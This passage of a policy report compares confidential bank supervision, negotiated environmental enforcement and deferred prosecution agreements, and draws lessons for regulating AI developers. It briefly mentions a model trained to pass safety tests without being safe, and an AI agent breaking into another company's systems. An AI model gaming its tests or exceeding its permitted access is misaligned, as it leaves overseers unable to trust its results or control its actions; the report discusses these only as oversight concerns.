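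*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) tests whether strict supervision reduces useful lending. It uses the abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient agency whose banks passed to stricter supervisors in 2011. Those banks then lent more to small businesses, apparently because the new supervisors made them manage their loans better.

Tarullo reads the research as a whole as evidence that supervision has made banks safer, though the studies address different questions and their findings are not all consistent. The studies also measure the combined effect of private and public steps. A closely watched bank gets more private notices and is also more likely to face a public order, so these results cannot show how much the private steps would achieve alone.

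### What changed in 1989

The FDIC first tried to publish its orders in 1985. A string of bank failures was draining the insurance fund, and Continental Illinois had cost it $1.1 billion the year before. The chairman, William Isaac, wanted depositors and investors to do more to police banks. Banks warned that publication would cause runs. Of the 768 letters the FDIC received, 57 supported the plan, and it stalled. Congress settled the matter only after the savings and loan collapse, with an August 1989 law that required all federal bank regulators to publish their final orders.

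Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared orders from before and after that law. The earlier orders were secret and hard to find. An earlier draft, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, describes several failed freedom-of-information requests to the FDIC and the National Archives. But the law also required regulators to publish a notice when they ended an order, even one from the secret years. If a regulator had issued an order in 1987 and lifted it in 1990, the notice revealed the bank's name, the type of order and the original date. The draft reports 193 such notices. The researchers later collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 by hand from the National Archives, and compared the whole group with orders issued between 1989 and 1997.

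The method misses any order that regulators lifted before August 1989. Banks typically take two to four years to get out of an order, so the draft goes back only four years before the law, which should keep the gaps small. A bank that failed under a secret order might also have left no notice, which would make the secret orders look less dangerous than they were.

Regulators issued more orders and stepped in sooner once the public could see the orders. They also relied more on signs that outsiders could check, such as bad loans. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* compares a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans with one at the 25th. The bank with more bad loans was 1.48 times as likely as the other to receive an order before the law made orders public, and 1.75 times as likely afterwards.

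The press seems to have been part of the reason. After 1989, regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue orders in places with higher news circulation, and they intervened 31 percent faster there. Local newspapers had no bearing on a bank's financial condition, so the researchers concluded that officials were protecting their own reputations. The Chinese experiment with pollution complaints similarly found that officials who already had the facts did more when others could see whether they acted.

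The orders became less useful to read. The average order grew 46 percent longer, required 5.5 more years of education to follow, and used more stock phrases. Publication is supposed to teach other firms what the law requires, but officials who expect critics to read every line have an incentive to rely on standard wording.

Uninsured deposits also fell at banks under a public order, most of all where the press reported it, but the effect was milder than the warnings of 1985 had suggested. Kleymenova and Tomy, in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, found that the money went mainly to nearby banks and came back in the years after the order ended. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, followed daily account data at one troubled bank. Uninsured depositors left after bad regulatory news, but the bank made up most of the loss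 by raising its interest rates to attract new insured depositors, who had little reason to care what the regulator thought.

Banks under public orders improved their capital ratios by 1 percent relative to banks without an order, and the quality of their loans also improved. But they were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks under orders in the years when orders were secret. They also failed 74 percent faster, or almost nine months earlier.

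Closing a doomed bank nine months sooner can save the insurance fund money, because losses can mount while an insolvent bank stays open, as they did when supervisors let such institutions keep operating during the savings and loan crisis. Closing a bank that would have recovered if its problems had stayed private only does harm. The figures don't separate these two kinds of bank, and Chicago Booth attributes the extra failures to depositors withdrawing their funds, which could cause either kind to fail.

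The late 1980s and early 1990s were also an unusual period for banks. Kleymenova and Tomy tested whether the savings and loan crisis or competition from savings and loans could explain their results, and the results held up. Congress also responded to the crisis by requiring regulators to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels, which would push them to issue orders earlier and rely more on visible signals whether or not the orders were public. The size of the estimates changed between drafts, though their direction did not. The evidence that publicity made regulators more active is fairly strong, but the evidence on bank failures is harder to interpret.

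### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served start-ups and technology companies, quadrupled in size in a few years. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with roughly 45 percent across the industry. It had put much of the money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. As rates climbed in 2022, the bank gave up its hedges against such losses. It also had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

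The bank's reported capital was well above the legal minimum because the rules let a bank of its size ignore losses on bonds it had not sold. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion. Supervisors are supposed to catch banks that, like this one, follow the rules but are not safe.

The Federal Reserve's supervisors missed some of the bank's problems altogether. Tarullo reads the official reviews and the published supervisory letters as showing that supervisors focused far more on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors on demand, than on how little liquidity it had. Nothing in the documents suggests that they recognised how dangerous it was to have so many large depositors in one industry.

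Supervisors saw other problems but pressed the bank too gently. In July 2022 it fell short on a new liquidity requirement, and supervisors took no action, perhaps accepting management's argument that the shortfall was "operational" and not real. When the bank's own models gave worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and supervisors did not respond quickly or forcefully. They were also slow to issue notices and lower the rating. When Tarullo asked a former senior supervisor what had gone wrong, the answer was "Everything." Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* recounts that the Fed's own review called its approach "too deliberative" and blamed a culture that kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus.

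On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $24 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day.

In terms of the earlier calculation, the bank had little reason to think supervisors would escalate, so the easiest course was to argue and wait. It's less clear that publicity would have saved the bank. A public order in the summer of 2022 might have forced it to raise capital while investors were still willing, or it might have started the run eight months earlier. The bank's financial statements already showed the losses on its bonds, and depositors stayed until the sale made those losses hard to ignore.

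The public knows this much only because the bank collapsed. Since 1991 the inspector general of each banking agency, an internal watchdog with access to the confidential files, has had to investigate any failure that causes a material loss to the insurance fund. Most of these reports concern very small banks, because the government has usually kept large ones from failing. The reviews of the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic gave outsiders their first real look at how supervisors deal with larger banks. The Fed also released many of its letters to Silicon Valley Bank, but the FDIC, which supervised the other two, did not do the same.

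Tarullo warns against judging supervision by such cases, because nobody publishes a report when a private notice leads a bank to fix a problem and survive. Reviewers who know the outcome will also find mistakes in decisions that looked reasonable at the time, and they may choose facts that protect some colleagues and blame others. Still, he thinks the failure of three of the country's 30 largest banks within weeks is a bad sign. He argues more broadly that politics pushes supervisors toward leniency in good times.

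### Fewer orders and higher thresholds

Regulators have also been using their public powers less often. Brookings counted formal actions from 2015 to 2025 and compared the years before and after the pandemic. The Federal Reserve's total fell by nearly half and the FDIC's by about a quarter, while the OCC's rose by 4 percent, almost entirely because of a spike in 2024. The number of banks also shrank by about 30 percent over the decade. Relative to the number of banks each agency supervises, the OCC became more active, the FDIC stayed roughly level, and the Fed still became much less active, since it lost only 16 percent of its banks. The decline continued under both parties, and no agency became more active under its Biden-era leadership.

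Fewer orders could mean that banks behave better, that supervisors settle more in private, or that supervisors find fewer problems and press banks less. Brookings doubts that banks under the Fed now behave so much better than similar state-chartered banks under the FDIC. A private notice that works is better than a public order that comes late, so Brookings goes too far in treating a move toward private settlement as a form of leniency. But outsiders cannot tell which of the three explanations is right, and Silicon Valley Bank became dangerous during the same years. The 1989 law requiring publication of orders was in force throughout, so publication does not guarantee that regulators will keep using their powers.

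The thresholds have since risen. In November 2025, the Fed gave its staff new operating principles, which its supervision chief, Michelle Bowman, described as sharpening the focus of supervision rather than narrowing it (Federal Reserve, 2025). According to Guynn and Williams (2026), under an April 2026 update, staff may issue a private notice over a threat to a bank's safety only if the problem has caused significant financial harm or creates "a significant probability of significant harm". A formal order on these grounds requires "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. Weaker concerns become observations, which the bank is free to ignore.

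The principles partly respond to what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors studied procedures and overlooked the bank's finances. They also require notices in plain language, so that an ordinary bank employee can understand the problem and how to fix it. A bank that finds its own fault and promptly starts to fix it will normally receive an observation instead of a formal notice. This reduces the penalty for candour, which the earlier calculation suggests is worth doing.

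Other parts could cause the same delay again. Supervisors were already too slow because they wanted more evidence, and they now need enough to show that their estimate of harm is plausible. When a bank reports a problem as fixed, they are normally expected to trust its internal auditors and close the matter without waiting to see whether the repair lasts. If the repair fails, they can issue a new notice. The Fed has also stopped most reviews that compare a practice across several large banks, which are a good way to spot an outlier.

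The OCC and FDIC put similar limits into a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that a private notice requires either a violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or "could reasonably be expected to" cause it. For a formal order over an unsafe practice, future harm must be likely. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports that the OCC also published its internal manual on private notices for the first time. The notices themselves remain confidential.

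### Who may see supervisory information

The same two agencies want to loosen the secrecy rules. The FDIC published its proposal on 30 June 2026, and the OCC published its own in early August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that a bank could share findings with affiliates, suppliers and possible merger partners without asking permission each time, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Both proposals would allow the release of records after 25 years. The OCC would also drop its references to criminal penalties.

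The industry complained that a bank relying on a software company for its compliance checks cannot easily fix a fault if it may not tell the company what examiners found. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) welcomes the change for that reason. Comments closed on 5 October 2026, and neither agency appears to have issued a final rule since.

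These changes would let more insiders see the findings but give the public almost no new access. The OCC's version would let banks give findings to trade associations and other non-profit bodies, which could combine them anonymously or use them to lobby for their members. The agency hopes this will also help academic research. But the bank would choose who receives the findings, so an industry group that wants to show that examiners are too harsh would get them more easily than a critic who suspects examiners are too soft.

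Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that in July the regulators promised to limit how they send and store the most sensitive exam material, to review more of it on the bank's premises, and to tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromises their data.

### What carries over to AI companies

The best argument for secrecy in bank supervision is the fear of a run, which does not apply to AI developers. Business customers may leave a developer after a public order, but they do so over months, and one customer's departure does not make the next one's position much worse. The last customers to leave do not lose their savings. The higher bank failure rate after 1989 is also a poor guide to how public orders would affect developers, since withdrawals seem to have caused it. An overseer can therefore publish an order against a developer with much less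 fear of accidentally destroying it.

The risk that publicity helps attackers justifies delaying disclosure for weeks or months while the developer repairs a weakness, but not for 25 years.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies fully to AI companies. An overseer needs developers to disclose failed safety tests and internal disagreements, just as bank examiners need to see doubtful loans. The overseer would also hold information about unrepaired flaws that hackers would want to steal, so bank regulators' practice of reading sensitive files on the firm's premises is worth copying.

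Kleymenova and Tomy's findings about officials should carry over to AI better than their findings about banks. Regulators acted more often and sooner under scrutiny, and that effect doesn't depend on depositors. AI regulators who must publish their orders will probably also write more boilerplate, which would be a greater loss than in banking because the field is so new.

Safety is hard to measure in both banking and AI. Tarullo points out that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure directly, so regulators rely on proxies such as capital ratios. A model's score on a safety test is also a proxy. A developer can train a model to pass the test without making it safe, much as banks wrote credit lines lasting just under a year to avoid capital requirements. This is a reason to rely on officials who can look inside the company and use their judgment, although such officials failed at Silicon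 Valley Bank.

AI overseers lack most of the routine powers that make a bank supervisor's private notice effective. They do not grant charters or insure deposits, and a developer does not need a good rating from them to expand. Proposals to supervise developers like banks must replace those powers, or private steps will depend entirely on the threat of fines and orders that the overseer has yet to use.

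It is also harder to publish anonymous statistics about AI companies than about banks. With more than 4,000 banks, a regulator can generally publish the number and subjects of its private notices without exposing any bank, though the FDIC decided that one large bank could be recognisable in a national total. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so almost any statistic about them would point to a particular company.

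The duty to investigate failures would be easier to apply to AI companies. The 1991 law gives the public an account of private supervision in the cases where it mattered most, without exposing every routine exchange. A legislature could require the same after a serious AI incident, but it would need a trigger as clear as a loss to the insurance fund. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the harm may be impossible to measure in money.

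## Negotiated compliance in environmental regulation

Like bank examiners, environmental agencies settle most problems by talking, but they can measure what a plant emits before and after a deal.

### Warnings, covenants and voluntary programmes

Most negotiation takes the form of informal enforcement. An inspector might find a broken filter or a month of missing records. The agency sends the plant a written warning that names the violation and sets a deadline for fixing it. The manager sends invoices or new test results to show the problem is fixed, and the agency closes the matter without a fine. If the plant misses the deadline, the agency can issue an administrative order, which binds the plant without a court's involvement, or ask government lawyers to sue.

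An agency can also bargain with a whole industry. From the early 1990s, the Dutch government signed covenants with sectors such as base metals and chemicals. Each covenant set targets, years ahead, for the sector's total pollution. Each company then wrote an environmental plan stating what it could contribute and by when, and revised it every four years. Local authorities used the plan when they wrote the company's permit. A company that did not join could expect a strict permit written without its input.

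Voluntary programmes ask for improvements that no law requires, so the agency cannot penalise companies that don't make them. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited several thousand companies to join its 33/50 programme, and about 1,300 did. Members would cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The EPA's Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, offered publicity and fewer routine inspections to plants with good records that promised to do more than the law required.

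### Why plants comply when fines are rare

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain a pattern now named after him. According to Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing*, the EPA rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still comply much of the time. American pulp and paper mills, for example, discharged only about half the organic waste their permits allowed.

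Harrington argued that a violation costs a plant more than the fine, because it changes how the agency treats the plant afterwards. Suppose a filter costs $10,000 a quarter to run and the law caps the fine at $15,000. The agency inspects an ordinary plant in one quarter out of four, on average. If it finds a violation, it only issues a warning, but it puts the plant on a watch list. It inspects listed plants in one quarter out of two, on average, fines them $15,000 for any violation, and takes them off the list after a clean inspection.

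A listed plant that leaves its filter off risks an average fine of $7,500, which is less than the $10,000 it saves. If it considered only this quarter, it would keep violating. But a clean inspection would return it to the ordinary group, where it could switch the filter off until the agency caught it again. If the plant gives each quarter 95 percent of the weight of the one before, leaving the list is worth about $13,000. Running the filter gives it an even chance of leaving, worth about $6,000 today. Adding the avoided fine makes compliance worth nearly $14,000, more than the $10,000 it costs.

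Over the years this plant spends a third of its time on the list, complies while listed, and never pays a fine. The agency inspects it once every three quarters on average. If the agency spread the same number of inspections evenly and fined every violation, the fines would average $5,000 a quarter and the plant would never run the filter.

Real enforcement is more complicated than the model. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result may not hold when plants differ and the agency does not know what compliance costs them. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people play firms in a laboratory. The players responded to the two groups, but less strongly than the model predicts.

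There are also rival explanations. In Norway, where inspectors seldom fine anyone, minor violations are common. Serious ones are rarer, but they carry a credible threat of harsh punishment, so there may be no paradox to explain. Heyes and Rickman suggest that an agency may overlook a company's breaches in one place in return for its compliance in another. An AI developer with many products and one main regulator could easily reach such a deal, and outsiders would see only the breach the regulator ignored.

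### What escalation is worth

The EPA keeps something like Harrington's watch list. Under the Clean Air Act, it can designate a plant a high priority violator, which brings more inspections and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much this system achieves.

Their 2018 working paper describes a Texas oil refinery where, in 2011, a worker closed a valve that should have stayed open, and benzene leaked from a part of the site that had no permission to emit it. The refinery became a high priority violator. The fine for a small release in 2012 was double the fine for similar earlier ones. Further releases brought more scrutiny until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal treatment.

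The researchers used records of inspections, fines, violations and investments at nearly all US plants in highly polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. They modelled each plant as weighing the cost of investing now against the trouble it expects from the regulator later, and estimated the costs that best explain what plants did. According to the working paper, being a high priority violator hurt the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, on top of the actual fines. The researchers suggest that part of this cost may come from damage to the plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours. An investment in pollution control was as costly as a $480,000 fine. The burden of the status alone would take 11 years to add up to that amount, so the higher fines that come with it matter too.

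In a simulation where the EPA fined every violator on the same scale, whatever its record, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent if the EPA collected the same total in fines. To keep pollution where it was, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519 percent. According to the working paper, making fines escalate more steeply than they already do would change little.

These results are simulated, because escalation was never actually abolished, and they depend on plants looking ahead as the model assumes. But they draw on a very large body of data and support the enforcement pyramid's advice to start mildly and reliably get tougher with plants that do not improve.

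Regulators need judgment to get tougher with the right plants. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test the effect of reducing inspectors' discretion. For two years, a randomly chosen group of plants received enough extra inspections to meet the official minimum, while the regulator visited the others as it saw fit. The extra inspections more than doubled the chance that the regulator would inspect a plant and cite it for a violation, but did not make the regulator more likely to find extreme polluters (plants emitting at least five times the limit) or impose costly penalties. Average pollution did not fall significantly.

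The explanation was that inspectors who chose their own visits already went to the plants they suspected most. The regulator reserved its expensive penalties for those plants, so an extra visit to a randomly chosen plant rarely led to anything. Because the extra inspections were assigned at random, the study is a strong test of their effect, but its estimate of the value of discretion again relies on a model. An AI regulator that examined every developer equally often might waste effort in the same way. Discretion worked in Gujarat because officials had some idea of who the worst polluters were, and a new AI regulator may not have similar knowledge about developers.

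### One mill's fine and the others' conduct

When an agency is tough with one plant, other plants also change their behavior. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward found that an additional fine against one American pulp or paper mill cut the rate of water pollution violations across its state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one, because they had learned that the regulator was willing to fine and raised their estimates of *e*, the chance of escalation.

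The result for the other mills is more convincing than the result for the fined mill. Regulators fine a mill when its record is unusually bad, and an unusually bad record tends to improve even without a fine. This problem matters less for the other mills. However, a state that starts issuing fines may also start enforcing in other ways, which could inflate the estimated effect of the fines.

An earlier version, Shimshack and Ward (2002), found that enforcement actions short of a fine had substantially less effect than fines, and that an extra inspection improved compliance only weakly. Warnings can still be useful, but they may work only because some warned plants later receive fines. This suggests that an agency that issued only warnings would soon lose most of its influence.

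Comparing friendly and strict enforcement is difficult for a related reason: inspectors find it easier to be friendly with a plant that already has a good record. Researchers such as Earnhart and Glicksman, who studied cooperative and coercive enforcement at American chemical plants, have to separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of the record.

### When promises are real

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Companies made 538 such disclosures or audit agreements, covering 957 facilities, in the year to September 2025, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn which companies kept their promises to police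 themselves.

Plants were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record. The plants chose whether to make the promise, so the study cannot show what self-policing would do at a plant that did not want it. But the finding about poor records suggests that the companies that most need to change are the least likely to do so through a promise.

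Selection affects judgments of the voluntary programmes more strongly. Members of 33/50 met the 50 percent target a year early, and Khanna and Damon (1999) credited the programme with large cuts among chemical companies. But the programme measured cuts from 1988, three years before it began, so members could count reductions they had already made. The law was also forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. When Gamper-Rabindran (2006) removed those two and accounted for the kinds of plant that joined, the programme no longer appeared to reduce emissions in several major industries. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) concluded that the members' cuts continued a trend already under way.

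The EPA's Performance Track programme admitted only plants that already had good records, so comparing its members with other plants showed little about the programme's effect. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no sound evidence that members performed better than similar plants outside the programme. Members differed from those plants in being more eager to deal with the government and the public. The EPA closed the programme in 2009.

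The Dutch covenants had more force because each plan fed into a binding permit. Bressers and de Bruijn evaluated the agreements and judged them broadly favourably. But a covenant that covers most of an industry leaves few similar companies outside it for comparison, and industry helped to set the targets. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) found that most such schemes had met their targets, but only a few had clearly achieved more than would have happened anyway. Similarly, an AI developer's announcement that it has kept all its voluntary safety commitments does not show whether those commitments required it to change anything.

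### What outsiders can see

Researchers could do this work because neither the agency nor the company fully controls the records of pollution. Plants that discharge into American rivers must regularly report what they release, and large facilities must report their toxic releases each year. The EPA publishes records of inspections, violations and penalties in a database called ECHO, which had more than 650,000 users in the 2025 fiscal year. Anyone can look up a plant and see whether the agency acted on a violation.

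Companies generate much of this data themselves, which leaves room for fraud. Hino Motors, a Toyota subsidiary, admitted to falsifying emissions data from 2010 to 2019, which allowed it to sell more than 105,000 engines that broke US standards. In 2025 a court fined it over $521 million, and it agreed to a civil penalty of $525 million. Self-reported data is useful largely because lying about it is a crime that prosecutors sometimes pursue.

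The largest settlements also need a judge's approval. When the EPA takes a polluter to court and the two sides settle, they write a consent decree, a settlement that becomes a court order. They negotiate in private, but the Justice Department normally publishes the draft and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. A judge then decides whether the terms are fair, reasonable and consistent with the law. If the company later breaks them, it pays penalties already set in the decree, and the government can return to the same judge.

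Administrative settlements, which make up most of the EPA's caseload, get less scrutiny than court settlements. In Inside Climate News's *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, Laura Thoms, a former Justice Department lawyer now at the environmental group Earthjustice, says there is usually no public input and no court to judge whether the deal is fair. An administrative settlement can also replace a lawsuit, as it did for Denka, which made synthetic rubber in Louisiana. The government sued the company in 2023 over emissions of chloroprene, a likely carcinogen, and dropped the suit in March 2025. In June 2026 the EPA and Denka reached an administrative settlement with a fine of just under $1 million.

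Citizens can also sue polluters when the government does not. Under the Clean Air Act they must give 60 days' notice, and they generally cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the same violation in court. This is close to the power that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give third parties as a safeguard against agencies growing too friendly with industry.

In a major test of that power, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's xAI in April 2026 over the electricity supply of its Colossus 2 data centre. Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, reports the allegation that xAI built and ran 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits or the best available pollution controls. The state's environmental authority had told the company that the turbines were exempt as long as they stayed portable and temporary.

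The federal government sided with xAI and asked to join the case as a plaintiff so that it could dismiss the suit, arguing that the NAACP could not sue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). On 19 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown let the government join but refused to let it end the suit (News Made Clear, *US environmental lawsuits fell sharply under Trump as coal inquiry faces scrutiny*, 2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines did not qualify for an exemption for mobile sources. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

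Researchers from MIT and Carbon Mapper have estimated that the site emits about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, some 19 times what they would expect from a permitted plant with 41 permanent turbines and pollution controls. They could make this estimate without xAI or a regulator releasing any information.

### The "compliance first" policy

On 5 December 2025 the EPA made negotiation its official starting point for enforcement. In *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025), then the acting head of enforcement, told staff to begin every case by asking how to achieve compliance most quickly and efficiently. Pritzlaff argued that staff had sometimes demanded more than the law required, which prolonged negotiations while violations continued. Staff should now offer advice and use informal steps, and turn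 to formal enforcement where those fail or do not fit the case. They may still act immediately in emergencies, against serious, blatant or knowing repeat violations, and against companies that refuse to hand over information.

As described, the policy fits the research fairly well. Bogardus (2025) reports in *Trump EPA Preaches 'Compliance First.' Does That Mean Enforcement Last?* that former officials said the agency already tried to secure compliance first, and warned that the new rules could stop staff from acting against repeat offenders. They worry because staff must refer any dispute over how the EPA reads a rule to more senior officials and may not settle it themselves, which gives companies an easy way to stall.

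The memo also weakens outside checks. It withdraws 2021 guidance that encouraged settlements that included independent audits, advanced monitoring and more public reporting of compliance data. Third-party audits now need approval from the head of enforcement. Settlements may not include supplemental projects, in which a polluter pays for local environmental or health work. Pritzlaff wrote that the agency must act swiftly to limit "abusive litigation tactics" in citizen suits.

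By its own count, the EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, the most in nine years. Of these, 49 ended in court, the fewest in the ten years the agency lists and down from 104 in 2016. The other 2,078 were administrative orders, and 47 percent of those required compliance but imposed no fine, up from 39 percent the year before. But that fiscal year began under the previous administration and ended in September 2025, before the memo. *Analysis Shows EPA's Enforcement Claims Are Misleading* (2026), by EDGI, a network of researchers who track federal environmental data, found that 87 percent of the air pollution cases closed in 2025 had begun before the change of president.

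The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, instead counted new cases in federal court records from each inauguration. Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term* and News Made Clear give these results:

| First year of | New lawsuits for the EPA | Lawsuits settled | Administrative penalties to 30 September, adjusted for inflation |
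|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term (2017) | 86 | 115 | $46 million |
| Biden's term (2021) | 67 | 112 | $49 million |
| Trump's second term (2025) | 16 | 40 | $41 million |

The group and the EPA measure different things, but both sets of figures show fewer cases going through the courts. The group also agrees with the EPA that administrative settlements rose. It found that nearly 40 percent of them concerned just two requirements, on industrial risk-management plans and drinking water systems.

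Most of this decline came before the memo, which was in force for only the last six weeks of the group's count. Inside Climate News, which looked further into 2026, found that under recent administrations about 60 percent of the EPA's administrative actions had imposed penalties and 40 percent had only required compliance. Since January 2025 those shares have roughly reversed. More than a third of all administrative orders required public water systems to finish their lists of lead pipes, at a median cost of less than $600 each. The agency had lost more than a quarter of its staff by the end of June 2026. The EPA does not appear to have published its own figures for fiscal 2026, the first year that the memo mostly covers.

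These numbers show how much the agency enforces, but do not yet show whether plants pollute more. The most worrying figures concern the plants that escalation is meant for. At the end of January 2026, almost 700 facilities had high priority violations of air pollution law dating back nearly three years, and only 12 percent had faced enforcement action in the past year. More than 3,000 facilities had been in significant breach of the Clean Water Act for at least three years, and only 2 percent had faced any action. Blundell and colleagues' simulations, and Harrington's before them, depend on the agency treating such plants differently from the rest.

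The policy may also undermine the self-reporting it is meant to encourage. If the agency rarely sues or issues fines, a company risks little by not reporting its violations, however friendly the inspectors are.

### Equivalents for AI companies

Regulators can measure a plant's emissions from outside, but AI oversight has no equivalent. Researchers can test a released model for some faults, but they cannot measure what unreleased models do inside a developer's systems, or how often a deployed model fails its users. Regulators depend on the developer's test results, as US officials depended on Hino's, and cannot easily check many of them.

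Public registers also contain little information. The AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, but it will mostly show which systems exist and what they are for, with no running record of failures, inspections and penalties. California's 2025 law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state but exempts the reports from public records requests. This confidentiality helps keep the reports candid, as it does in banking. A register of official responses, with the technical details of unrepaired flaws removed, would still let outsiders notice when a regulator had stopped acting, as they did with the EPA.

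The nearest thing to a consent decree is a clause in the AI Act that lets the Commission accept a developer's promises about a serious risk, make them binding and close the matter. No judge has to approve the terms. The Commission could copy part of the American procedure by publishing a draft and inviting comments, which would give deployers who built on the model a chance to point out omissions.

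In Europe, approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers, whereas only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalties under SB 53. The NAACP can take xAI to court over its turbines because the Clean Air Act lets citizens enforce a permit requirement, but no federal law lets it enforce safety rules in a similar way for the models that those turbines power. Even in Europe, a consumer group would have trouble proving a breach without data like those that let researchers estimate the Southaven emissions.

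## Deferred prosecution agreements

A polluter that settles with the EPA usually faces a civil penalty, but a company under criminal investigation could be convicted. American prosecutors often use the threat of conviction to negotiate an agreement instead. A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) puts the charge on hold for a few years, while under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) prosecutors normally file no charge. Both are negotiated privately, and most are published.

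### How prosecutors and companies reach a deal

An investigation may start with a whistleblower, a regulator or the company itself. Alexander and Arlen explain in *Does Conviction Matter?* that a US company is criminally liable for the crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employees disobeyed orders and the company had an effective compliance programme. This leaves companies with little defence, so trials are rare.

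Most companies hire a law firm to investigate and then hand prosecutors what it finds. Prosecutors reward this cooperation with a lower penalty and a milder settlement because they need the company's emails and payment records and want help convicting the people responsible. Alexander and Arlen see help with these convictions as a main benefit of DPAs, since employees who expect their employer to turn them in have more reason to obey the law. Cooperation can cost more than the penalty. Walmart agreed in 2019 to pay $137 million over foreign bribery, but Shirley (2023) reports in *Crime and Punishment* that the company put the cost of its investigations and compliance work at more than $900 million.

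The two sides then negotiate the charge, the penalty, the company's duties and a statement of facts. The company accepts the statement as true and promises not to contradict it. If it later breaks the deal, prosecutors can normally use the statement against it at trial, which leaves it with almost no defence.

To set the penalty in a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors start from the federal sentencing guidelines' range for the offence and subtract credit for cooperation. The legal scholar Kaleb Byars examined all 39 DPAs in a public registry from 2021 to 2024 and found that the penalties were regularly well below what a court would have imposed, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*.

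The duties mostly concern compliance. Shirley collected 127 DPAs and NPAs that US public companies signed between 2001 and 2018. Of these, 88 required the company to create or change a compliance programme, 19 required it to appoint someone to run one, and 36 required an independent monitor. A monitor is an outsider, usually a lawyer, whom the company pays to examine its conduct and report to prosecutors. The public rarely sees the reports. When a customer of the bank HSBC asked to see the monitor's report, a trial judge agreed to release a version of it, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2017.

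At the end of the term, prosecutors decide whether the company has kept its promises. If they are satisfied, they drop the charge. If not, they can extend the term or declare a breach and prosecute. A guilty plea can contain nearly all the same terms, and the main differences lie in the record it leaves and in what a judge can do:

| | NPA | DPA | Guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Usually none | Filed, then dropped if the company complies | Filed, and the company has a conviction |
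| Judge's role | Usually none | Receives the agreement but cannot rewrite its terms | Can reject the plea |
| Publication | Prosecutors decide | Normally in the court file | In the court file |
| If the company breaks the terms | Prosecutors can file the charge | Prosecutors can revive the charge | The court can punish a breach of probation |

### What a conviction adds

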